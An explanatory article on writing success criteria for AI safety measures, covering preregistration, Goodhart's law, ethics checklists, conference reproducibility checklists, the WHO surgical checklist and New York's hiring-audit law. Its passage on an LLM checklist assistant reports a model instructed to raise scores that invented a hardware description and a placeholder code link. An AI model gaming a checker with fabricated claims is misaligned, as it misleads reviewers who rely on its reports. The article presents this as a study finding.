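# Stating Success Criteria Before an AI Safety Measure Is Deployed

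## What it means to state success criteria in advance

A *safety measure* is anything a government, company or professional body adopts to reduce harm from AI, such as a checklist for developers, a law requiring audits, a test before release, or a company policy on dangerous capabilities. A *success criterion* is a statement, made before a safety measure goes into use, of what result will count as the measure having worked. Most AI safety measures have gone into use without one. The practice of writing success criteria comes from clinical trials and from program evaluation, the branch of social science that asks whether policies achieve their aims. In that field, the psychologist Donald Campbell was urging governments to treat reforms as experiments as early as 1969.

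### A review with a perfect score

A hypothetical firm sells chat assistants to pharmacies, gyms and landlords, and releases forty products a year. In January its directors adopt a pre-release safety review "to make our products safer". Three employees try out each product, fill in a form and may ask the developers for changes. A year later the firm reports that 100% of its products went through review.

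The 100% figure may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the products did less harm. The reviewers may have approved all forty with little scrutiny, or they may have found a fault in every one, which the developers then ignored. The figure would still be 100% even if harm had doubled over the year.

Completed reviews are an *output*, something the safety measure directly produces. The *outcome* is the change in the world that the measure is for, in this case fewer customers hurt by what an assistant told them. A *theory of change* is the chain of steps and assumptions by which the output is supposed to lead to the outcome. The firm never wrote its theory down, but it must be roughly that reviewers notice hazards, developers fix them, the fixes survive later updates, and the hazards would otherwise have hurt someone. Any of these can fail, and the 100% figure shows only that the reviews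 were completed.

Suppose the firm does better and counts injuries, which fall by a third. But in June it also switched all its products to a newer, more careful language model. Perhaps injuries would have fallen that much anyway. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the measure. Nobody can observe it, so an evaluator needs a comparison to stand in for it.

Injuries are also hard to count, because most customers who get bad advice never tell the firm. The firm will probably count complaints instead, using them as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for an outcome that is hard to measure. But a proxy can improve while the outcome gets worse. The drug torcetrapib improved patients' cholesterol levels, a standard proxy for the risk of heart disease, yet patients who took it with a statin died at a rate 58% higher than patients on the statin alone, according to *Clinical Efficacy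 and Safety of Ezetimibe on Major Cardiovascular Endpoints*.

A *margin* is the largest difference that will be treated as unimportant. For example, hardly anyone would pay three salaries to make complaints 2% lower. The margin has to be set before the data come in, because afterwards 2% can start to look like an encouraging trend.

### The six parts of a success criterion

A complete success criterion has six parts. Here they are with the firm's goal rewritten to include all of them.

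| Part | Question | The firm's new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What should change in the world? | Fewer customers receive advice that could injure them |
| Measurement | Who counts it, and how? | Outside raters, who do not know which products went through review, read 1,000 randomly drawn conversations per product and apply a written definition of dangerous advice |
| Comparison | What stands in for the counterfactual? | The panel has time for only 20 of the 40 products in the first year; a lottery picks them, and the other 20 are the comparison |
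| Threshold | How large a difference counts? | Dangerous conversations are rarer among reviewed products by more than a margin of 10%, with the whole 95% confidence interval beyond the margin |
| Date | When does the counting stop? | After each product's first six months on sale, with the result due by 30 September of the following year |
| Decision rule | What will the firm do for each possible result? | Keep the review if it passes the threshold; withdraw it if the whole interval falls short of 10%; otherwise repeat the lottery for one more year, and withdraw the review unless it then passes |

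The confidence interval is there to deal with luck. It is a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and the method that produces it catches the true effect 95 times in 100. Say the raters find 200 dangerous conversations among the unreviewed products and 140 among the reviewed ones. That is a 30% reduction, with an interval from about 13% to about 44%, so the firm keeps the review. If they find 20 and 14, the reduction is again 30%, but the interval now stretches from a 65% reduction to a 39% increase, and the firm has to go another year. (Both intervals treat the conversations as independent. Conversations with the same product resemble one another, so honest intervals would be somewhat wider.)

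The directors have to choose the 10% by weighing the burden of the review against the harm of an injury, because no formula produces it. Reasonable people would pick different numbers, but it is useful for the directors to pick theirs before they know the result.

The *decision rule* states what will be done for each possible result. It is probably the most uncomfortable part to write, because someone has to specify when a popular safety measure will be withdrawn. Without a decision rule, a measure can miss its threshold and continue unchanged.

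### Preregistration and the faults it exposes

A criterion kept private is easy to revise. Researchers address this with *preregistration*, a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, measures and analysis, made before anyone sees the data.

*Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of preregistration. Before collecting their data, or at the latest before analysing it, researchers write down what they expect to find, what they will measure and on whom, how they will process the data, which statistical tests they will run, and what conclusions those tests will support. They upload the document to a registry such as the Open Science Framework, whose standard form has 14 compulsory questions. The registry dates the document, and any later change leaves a trace. The final paper should link to the record and report every planned test.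 Researchers can also report things they noticed along the way, but as exploratory findings, which are ideas for the next study to test.

Preregistration allows researchers to change their plans, provided they note each departure and give a reason. Binney and colleagues repeat the phrase that a registration is "a plan not a prison". Researchers can also register in advance how they will respond to a particular result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives the example of researchers who commit to lengthening the context by 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) if a pilot test proves too hard, with accuracy below 20%.

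A reader can use the record to catch *outcome switching*, which means reporting a different measure of success from the one originally planned. One trial was registered with sharpness of vision at six months as its primary outcome, or main measure of success, but the published paper instead reported the number of people who became short-sighted over three years. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) cites this example from earlier work. It pooled checks on 6,314 studies, nearly all medical, and estimated that between 29% and 37% had at least one mismatch in a primary outcome. Some researchers may have declared the change openly, but many of the checks did not record whether they had.

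Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, were stricter and counted only undeclared changes. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in a six-week period and found such changes in 58. All five journals endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid them. The team sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

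Researchers often change a success criterion by changing when it is assessed. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major mismatch in 76 of 285 registered trials in gastroenterology and hepatology, and in 32 of those 76 the researchers had changed the time of assessment. If a criterion has no date, people can decide afterwards when to assess it, and nobody could show that they had changed anything.

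Preregistration also exposes analyses chosen after seeing the data. A researcher can keep the same outcome but change which cases to exclude, how to treat missing answers, or which statistical test to run. Each choice can be defensible by itself. Vaccaro illustrates the problem with an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The experiment ran in 2,430 versions that differed in such things as the model, the instructions and the handling of outliers. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher who ran a few hundred versions and published one could report almost any result, quite possibly in good faith.

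Some arithmetic shows how much damage free choice can do. Suppose a safety measure has no effect whatever on 20 independent outcomes, and an evaluator tests each of them at the conventional 5% level, at which a test of a nonexistent effect comes out "significant" one time in twenty. Each test has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, and the chance of at least one false positive is therefore

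1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

On average, half of these flukes will make the measure look harmful, and an evaluator looking for benefits will ignore them. Even if the measure does nothing, the chance of at least one favorable fluke among 20 outcomes is still 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. If the evaluator names a single outcome in advance, the chance is 2.5%. Real outcomes are seldom independent, since complaints and refunds, for example, tend to rise together. This usually lowers the 64% chance of at least one fluke in either direction, though rarely to anywhere near 5%.

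### What happened to heart-disease trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known evidence that stating success criteria in advance matters in practice. Kaplan and Irvin found 55 large randomised trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease in adults, funded between 1970 and 2012 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder of medical research. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, but all of the later ones had, at ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000.

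Nobody assigned some trials to register and others not to, so this is a comparison of two eras that also differed in other ways. It cannot show that half the old successes were artefacts of free choice. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The institute was directly involved in most of the later trials, while the earlier ones had mostly been the investigators' own projects. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some rival explanations (the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, from 60% to 64%), but they say they cannot call the link causal.

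Their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened. These trials registered before publication, but that is a weaker standard than registering before the first patient enrolled. The sample is also small, so two successes in 25 are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%. That upper figure is close to the rate in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, which found that 33 of a broader set of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

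A less famous result from the same paper is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on comparing trials from different eras. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their outcome at the end, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success with the same drugs, patients and data.

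Comparisons of trials from the same period show the same pattern. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) reported favourable results, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). These comparisons are also imperfect, because researchers who skip registration may well run weaker trials in other respects.

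Registration does little if nobody reads the record. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) looked at 2,006 sports science articles from 2024. They found that 45% of preregistered studies with a hypothesis fully supported it, compared with 56% of those that weren't preregistered, a difference they call negligible. When they checked the registrations for 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, they found that 93 had registered either no hypothesis or a different one.

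In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a comparison in which 56% of such papers failed to support their main hypothesis, compared with 4% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for their riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap, but those ideas would have to be much riskier to explain all of it.

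### Goodhart's law

Publishing a success criterion can make it less informative, because everyone with a stake in the result then knows which number to target. This risk is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a metric tends to become less useful once people aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

English hospitals had a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the Independent Social Research Foundation (ISRF), recounts what the researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found when they investigated the good results. Managers had brought in extra emergency staff and cancelled operations elsewhere while performance was being measured. The four hours started at admission, so managers also kept patients waiting in ambulances until they were sure of meeting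 the target.

Deliberate gaming is only one of the ways a yardstick fails. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a list of four, drawn up by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and all four could strike the invented firm:

- Complaints follow harm only loosely, so the product with the fewest complaints may just have been lucky.
- Hiding the complaint form cuts complaints and leaves the harm where it was.
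- Developers who study the raters' definition of dangerous advice may train an assistant to stay just outside it.
- A link that holds in the ordinary range can break at the extreme. An assistant that refuses every question never gives dangerous advice.

The refusing assistant would easily meet all six parts of the firm's rewritten criterion. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate than a loose link between the measure and the goal, because behaviour changes sharply only once someone optimises the measure hard enough. The firm could guard against it by adding a second outcome with its own threshold, such as the share of harmless questions the assistants answer.

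The same problem arises in AI development. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants there in private and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. When scores depend partly on luck, the best of 27 will tend to overstate how good its model is, for the same reason that one of 20 useless outcomes will often look like a success. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

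Their main recommendation is to publish every score with no option to retract, which stops selective reporting but doesn't stop people from tailoring their work to the test. Withholding some details helps with that. The firm can publish its definition of harm, its threshold and its decision rule without revealing which conversations the raters will draw. The hospital managers could target the measurement because they knew which weeks counted. The plan itself can also stay private for a time, since the Open Science Framework dates a registration when it is made and lets researchers withhold it for up to four years.

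## Ethics checklists and responsible-AI toolkits

Technology companies, universities and charities have published hundreds of real counterparts to the invented firm's review form, usually under the label *responsible AI*. They promise to help developers notice and fix ethical problems in AI systems. The simplest are checklists such as Deon, a list of ethical questions for data scientists. Others are documentation templates such as datasheets, which record where a dataset came from and what it is fit for, or software toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, which measures how a model's errors differ between groups of people. Some are games that get product teams talking about what could go wrong.

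### From a ticked box to a safer product

A checklist item can fail more often than it works, even when each step it depends on is fairly reliable. Suppose an item asks whether the team has compared a loan model's errors for men and women. It protects people only if a developer reads it, notices that the model turns down too many creditworthy women, has the time and authority to act on it, and changes the model. If each step succeeds 70% of the time once the earlier ones have (a made-up figure), the item leads to a changed product in 0.7^4 ≈ 0.24 of cases, or about one in four.

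For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, workflows and training for responsible AI. The process broke down early, because the data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only the part about data sources, which she needed for her own task. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. Anyone counting completed templates would have recorded that team as a success. The study covered a single organisation, though the researchers heard similar stories from colleagues elsewhere.

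Developers who do engage can still miss the problem, or see it but be unable to act. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. It describes developers who tried to make a model fair by deleting the column for sex, which achieves little if other columns, such as occupation, carry much of the same information. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development.

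Nahar and colleagues also tried to help practitioners notice harms. They had a language model write short stories about surprising and severe harms that a practitioner's own kind of system might cause. In one, a maintenance algorithm neglects an elevator because only one disabled employee uses it. In a controlled study with 29 practitioners, those who saw these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw plainer stories, and found about five times as many new categories of harm. The researchers did not follow participants back to work to see whether any product changed.

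### What the makers of these tools have tested

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, studied how people evaluate such tools. Their search in late 2022 found 243 candidates. They excluded 98, mostly because these were broad statements of principle, bare algorithms, services or proposals. From the remaining 145 they chose 27 to cover a range of types, makers and stages of development, and collected 37 publications that discuss them. Companies made 15 of the 27.

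One of three researchers copied the passages about evaluation. Two of the three labelled the passages and grouped the labels into themes over several rounds, and all three discussed the final set. They drew the categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand, so the work is exploratory in preregistration terms.

They found that evaluators mostly tested *usability*, meaning how easily the intended users can work with a tool. Evaluators seldom tested *effectiveness*, meaning whether use of the tool causes the desired change in a given setting. Nine of the publications used workshops, seven relied on worked examples and seven on follow-up surveys. Only four discussed effectiveness directly:

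- Two looked at the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops.
- Another attributed a workshop guide's impact on society to its effectiveness in helping people explore ethical questions.
- The remaining one observed that measures based on users capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

As Berman and colleagues describe them, none of the four tested whether a product came out less harmful.

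A usability test can favor the less effective tool. Designers wanted tools that fit into a developer's existing workflow and need little or no new code, but the case for having these tools is that existing workflows let problems through. A tool that interrupts people and makes them argue might score worse on convenience yet do more good.

The test settings also left out much of what goes wrong in companies. Researchers typically had one person work alone with the tool and a public dataset, such as US census records from 1994. In one study, they told participants to imagine that they were the decision-maker for their team, but real developers often lack that authority, according to Deng and colleagues' review.

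Berman and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so four in 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. Companies may also have run better tests and kept them private, and a company that promotes a tool has little to gain from publishing a test the tool might fail. But a regulator or customer deciding whether to rely on a tool can't use unpublished evidence.

Berman and colleagues look to education for a better model. The US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse judges evaluations of curricula and teaching programmes against published standards and tells schools which evaluations to trust. Schools are a fair comparison because studies are also hard to run there. Pupils change classes halfway through and teachers go on strike, but researchers still manage to compare pupils who got a new curriculum with similar pupils who didn't.

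The three researchers list requirements for a future framework. An evaluator would write down the tool's theory of change, measure each step where possible, list rival explanations, and report who took part and in what kind of workplace. Their example is a template for documenting datasets. Its theory of change is that if the people who make a dataset record its relevant characteristics, and developers read that record before choosing the dataset, then teams will use datasets only for suitable tasks. An evaluator could check each part separately by auditing the records, logging whether anyone opens them, and comparing how often teams with and without the template misuse a dataset.

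The last comparison is the hardest to make. An evaluator can randomly assign people in a laboratory, which gives a clean comparison in an artificial setting, or follow teams in several companies for months, which is realistic but leaves many other possible explanations for the results. Berman and colleagues concede that their field has not agreed on outcome measures or on what a control group would be. They also acknowledge that too much emphasis on evaluation could suppress new ideas, and that software tools keep changing during a study. The objection about new ideas has some force for early prototypes, but much less for a tool that a company already cites as evidence of responsible conduct.

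### What has improved in companies

Two years later, Deng and colleagues found more activity but hardly any more experiments. Of the 161 studies they reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and two used controlled experiments. The review included only research with industry practitioners, so it left out tests of fairness algorithms alone. Even so, researchers have questioned thousands of practitioners about this work and very rarely compared those who had a tool with similar people who did not.

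The review does document changes. Between 2019 and 2022, many developers told researchers they had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and those who found a bias often did so by accident. More recent studies describe specialised jobs, standing procedures for fairness testing, and companies where good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and in the second interviews they said their field now took AI ethics more seriously. In the early studies, fairness checklists were rarely part of daily practice, but by 2024 data scientists and product managers were rewriting the items to suit their own work.

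These changes matter because a checklist can only help if people use it. But they are changes in awareness, staffing and paperwork, not measured reductions in harm. Most of the evidence also comes from interviews with practitioners, and three years of company training teaches people what to say about fairness whether or not their products become fairer. More than 120 of the studies still report that even people assigned to this work lack the expertise for it. Most of the research concerns older predictive systems, such as models that score loan applicants, so it may not apply to companies that build large generative models.

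Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation adopts the forms and committees a rule calls for but otherwise carries on as before. They draw on Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by building up personnel procedures. Courts came to accept these procedures as evidence of good faith, even where employers had not changed how they treated workers. A completed AI checklist could likewise be accepted as evidence of good faith when the organisation's practices have not changed.

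### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

Research conferences have given checklists to thousands of authors and kept the answers, so the data on these checklists are much better. Their main aim is *reproducibility*, meaning another team can run the same experiment on the same data and get similar results. More recent versions also include questions about ethics and misuse.

NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, made its reproducibility checklist compulsory in 2019. Authors had to say whether their paper included each item. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that authors said they had clearly defined the statistics they reported in 87% of submissions, yet judged that error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, did not apply in 36%. When the organisers asked reviewers whether the answers had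 been useful for evaluating the submission, 34% said yes.

The completed answers are an output, and the 34% figure reflects opinions about that output. The conference also asked for the code behind accepted papers, and the share that provided it rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. Shared code is also an output, but a more valuable one because other people can run it. It is unclear how much of the rise was due to the policy, since code sharing was becoming more common across the field. The outcome would be a larger share of papers whose results hold up when others try to reproduce them. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence of an effect on the quality of papers. They list the checklist's effect on soundness, the accuracy of authors' answers and the reliability of reviewing as questions for later research.

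They nevertheless count the 34% among their encouraging signs. No threshold was fixed in advance, so a reader could just as easily emphasize the two-thirds of reviewers who did not find the answers useful. They also note that reviewers who found the checklist useful gave papers higher scores, and infer that it helps both reviewers and authors. It seems at least as likely that good papers come with carefully completed checklists.

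Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, introduced a similar checklist in 2020. Its creators did state an aim, to improve the reporting of experimental setups and results. This aim concerns outputs, but it can at least be tested. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Earlier researchers had checked 50 papers from 2018 by hand, which provided a baseline for ten items. Eight of the ten appeared more often after the checklist was introduced.

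The "before" and "after" figures are not directly comparable, because the first come from people who read the papers and the second from authors describing their own. At NeurIPS, authors said they had supplied code with 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. Applying the same discount to their own data, Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true rate of code sharing may be 33%, where authors reported 46%. Inflation of that size could account for a modest improvement on any item.

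Researchers answered yes to every checklist item on 664 submissions. At each of the four conferences, the acceptance rate for these papers was 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these researchers were just getting past the form. They also found that, after any initial gain, reporting hardly changed over the year they studied.

Reviewers at two of these conferences also rated the checklist, calling it "very useful" in 17% of cases and "somewhat useful" in another 60%. So the share of reviewers who find a reproducibility checklist useful is 17%, 34% or 77%, depending on how the organisers word the question and which answers they add up. (Reviewers at NeurIPS could also reply that they hadn't read it.) An organiser could therefore choose a favourable figure without saying anything false.

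By 2024 the NeurIPS checklist had 15 questions. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that compared each of an author's checklist answers with the paper and suggested improvements. Volunteers made 234 submissions. In the 78 responses to a follow-up survey, about 70% of respondents said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 reported inaccurate feedback and 14 reported excessive strictness.

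Authors who say they intend to revise a paper may not do so. Goldberg and colleagues had no control group and claim no causal effect, but they had limited evidence of what authors actually did, because 40 papers were submitted for a second check. In 39 of these, the authors had rewritten at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. The added length may reflect improvements to the papers, or the authors may simply have written longer justifications.

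The researchers then showed that the assistant's scores could rise without any change to the paper. They told a second language model to raise the scores by rewriting only the justifications, and after three rounds, scores had gone up on 14 of the 15 questions. The model had invented a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and supplied a placeholder link in place of real code. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it would matter a great deal if a conference used such an assistant to police its authors. Today's models would probably make fewer of the mistakes that authors complained about in 2024, but the study would still lack a control group.

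NeurIPS could test the checklist properly by giving it to a random half of authors and having other teams try to reproduce papers from both halves. The conference has experimented on itself before. In 2014 its organisers sent a tenth of all submissions to two separate groups of reviewers to see how often they disagreed. The obstacle is the amount of work. Pineau and colleagues cite an earlier project that reproduced 63.5% of the results in 255 papers. Starting from that rate, an evaluator would need about 335 papers in each half, or 670 attempts at reproduction, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points at the conventional 5% significance level. By comparison, when the conference invited volunteers to reproduce accepted papers in 2019, they produced 84 reports that went through review.

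### The surgical checklist, judged by deaths and complications

Pineau and colleagues cite a precedent from medicine, the World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist. Staff go through its 19 items aloud at set points before, during and after an operation, confirming, for example, the patient's identity and the site of the incision. Unlike the makers of AI checklists, its designers tested its effect on the outcome they cared about.

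Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) piloted the WHO surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel* notes that the hospitals represented a variety of economic circumstances. Each hospital recorded deaths and major complications for a period before introducing the checklist and again afterwards. Five years later, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the adoption of such checklists by nearly every hospital in a large province. They used administrative health records to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

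| | Haynes and colleagues (2009) | Urbach and colleagues (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Operations | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 109,341 before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Both changes in the pilot were statistically significant, and neither change in Ontario was. The pilot's complication rate fell from 11% to 7%, which is a drop of four percentage points, or 36% of the original rate. Later papers report this drop differently. *Surgical checklists* gives it as 36%, while *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* gives it as about 4%. Both are correct, so a success criterion has to specify whether a change is measured in percentage points or relative to the original rate.

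One explanation for the different results is that Ontario's staff completed the checklist without really using it. The pilot hospitals had local teams who introduced the checklist and trained their colleagues. Ontario's hospitals adopted it as the province was moving to make them publish their compliance rates, and they reported using it in more than nine operations out of ten. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial published alongside the Ontario study that staff had probably not really used it. The data scientists who filled in their templates afterwards for the benefit of clients were doing something similar.

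Ontario's patients also started at lower risk. Their death rate of 0.71% was within the range of 0.4% to 0.8% that *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel* gives for surgery in developed countries, so there were fewer deaths for a checklist to prevent. The Ontario result doesn't rule out a benefit either, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That excludes anything close to the pilot's halving of deaths, but not a 10% reduction, which many surgeons would think worth a couple of minutes per operation. Whether the study shows failure depends on how small a reduction would still count as success, and people who argue about it now are choosing that threshold after seeing the result.

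Alternatively, the pilot may have exaggerated the effect. It had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during the year would have counted in the checklist's favour, and staff knew that researchers were watching. Ontario's study had no comparison hospitals either, but a general improvement in surgery would have made the checklist look better than it was, so the lack of a comparison group can't explain why so little changed. Comparisons between facilities that use the checklist and those that don't are also hard to interpret. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, found that checklist use was associated with significantly fewer deaths around surgery, though not with significantly fewer infections. Well-run facilities may be better at both using checklists and performing surgery.

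Several of these explanations are probably partly right. Leape's is the hardest to settle because it depends on what staff did in the operating theatre. The pilot researchers measured this as well as deaths. According to *Mortality audit in general surgery unit and lessons learned*, compliance with standards of care rose by 65% in the eight hospitals, which is some evidence that the checklist changed outcomes by changing behaviour. The Ontario researchers had only the hospitals' own reports of compliance. Deaths had barely changed, but the researchers couldn't tell whether surgical teams had used the checklist without benefit or had only ticked the boxes.

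## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, forbids employers to use software that screens job applicants unless an outside auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. Employers' own assurances are therefore not enough, whereas Ontario took its hospitals' word. The city was the first government to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and it began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

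### What the law requires and what it leaves out

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score résumés or recommend whom to interview. The statute and the city's 2023 rule for applying it, both in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), give employers three main duties:

- Every year, an auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the software vendor must test the tool for differences between the sexes and between racial and ethnic groups.
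- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, with the date it began using the tool.
- At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city about it and about the characteristics it will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

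A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts separately.

The law applies to hiring and promotions, for jobs based at an office in the city and for remote jobs attached to one. But it covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rule, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. For example, an employer needs an audit if a software score makes up 40% of a hiring decision and nothing else makes up more than 30%. If the employer raises the interview's weight to 40% as well, it no longer needs the audit, even though the software hasn't changed.

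The law sets no limit on how unequally a tool may treat different groups. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, tells employers in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law doesn't require any specific action whatever an audit finds, although other discrimination laws still apply. Employers don't have to send their audits to the city, which keeps no central register. The law places no duties on vendors and doesn't require auditors to look at age or disability.

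Neither the statute nor the rule specifies what result would count as success, and neither requires anyone to check. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the stated purpose of the sponsor, council member Laurie Cumbo, was to curb unjust hiring practices and promote equality. That purpose describes an outcome but includes none of the other five parts of a success criterion.

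### The impact ratio

The main result of each audit is a set of *impact ratios*. For a tool that decides who goes forward, the auditor first works out each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who go forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for a job, and the software passes 30 of the men and 14 of the women:

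- Men's selection rate: 30 ÷ 60 = 50%
- Women's selection rate: 14 ÷ 40 = 35%
- Women's impact ratio: 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

Under a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The software in the example has a ratio below 0.8, and would have had to pass 16 women to reach that threshold. A ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle a discrimination case, and Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule.

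A small group's ratio can change a lot if the software selects just one more person. The city's rule includes a sample audit with 23 ratios, and only one is below 0.8. It is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the software selected 7 out of 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. To avoid such chance results, the rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women make up less than 1%, so an auditor could leave out the only ratio in the sample that might cause concern.

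Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

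### How publishing audits was supposed to reduce discrimination

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, reconstructed how the law was meant to work. In their account, published audits would inform job seekers and expose employers to federal enforcement, and this pressure would lead employers to stop using their tools or switch to fairer ones. The table breaks that account into smaller steps, with a possible test for each.

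| Step | How someone could test it |
|---|---|
| Employers that use covered tools commission audits | Inspect a random sample of employers, including those with no published audit |
| The audit reflects how the employer uses the tool | Recalculate the ratios from the employer's own applicant records |
| Applicants find the audit and understand it | Ask people to look for it and explain what it means |
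| Applicants, regulators or lawyers act on a bad result | Track applications, complaints and lawsuits after bad audits |
| Employers and vendors repair or drop biased tools | Follow each tool, by version number, from year to year |
| Employers reject fewer people because of race or sex | Compare hiring before and after the law, in New York and elsewhere |

The fourth step gives employers a reason to undermine the first. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 provides evidence to anyone who might sue it and to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500) and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client with a bad audit not to publish it.

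### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested the first and third steps a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students searched each employer's website and job listings for up to 30 minutes. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

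They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time had published 14 audits and 12 notices.

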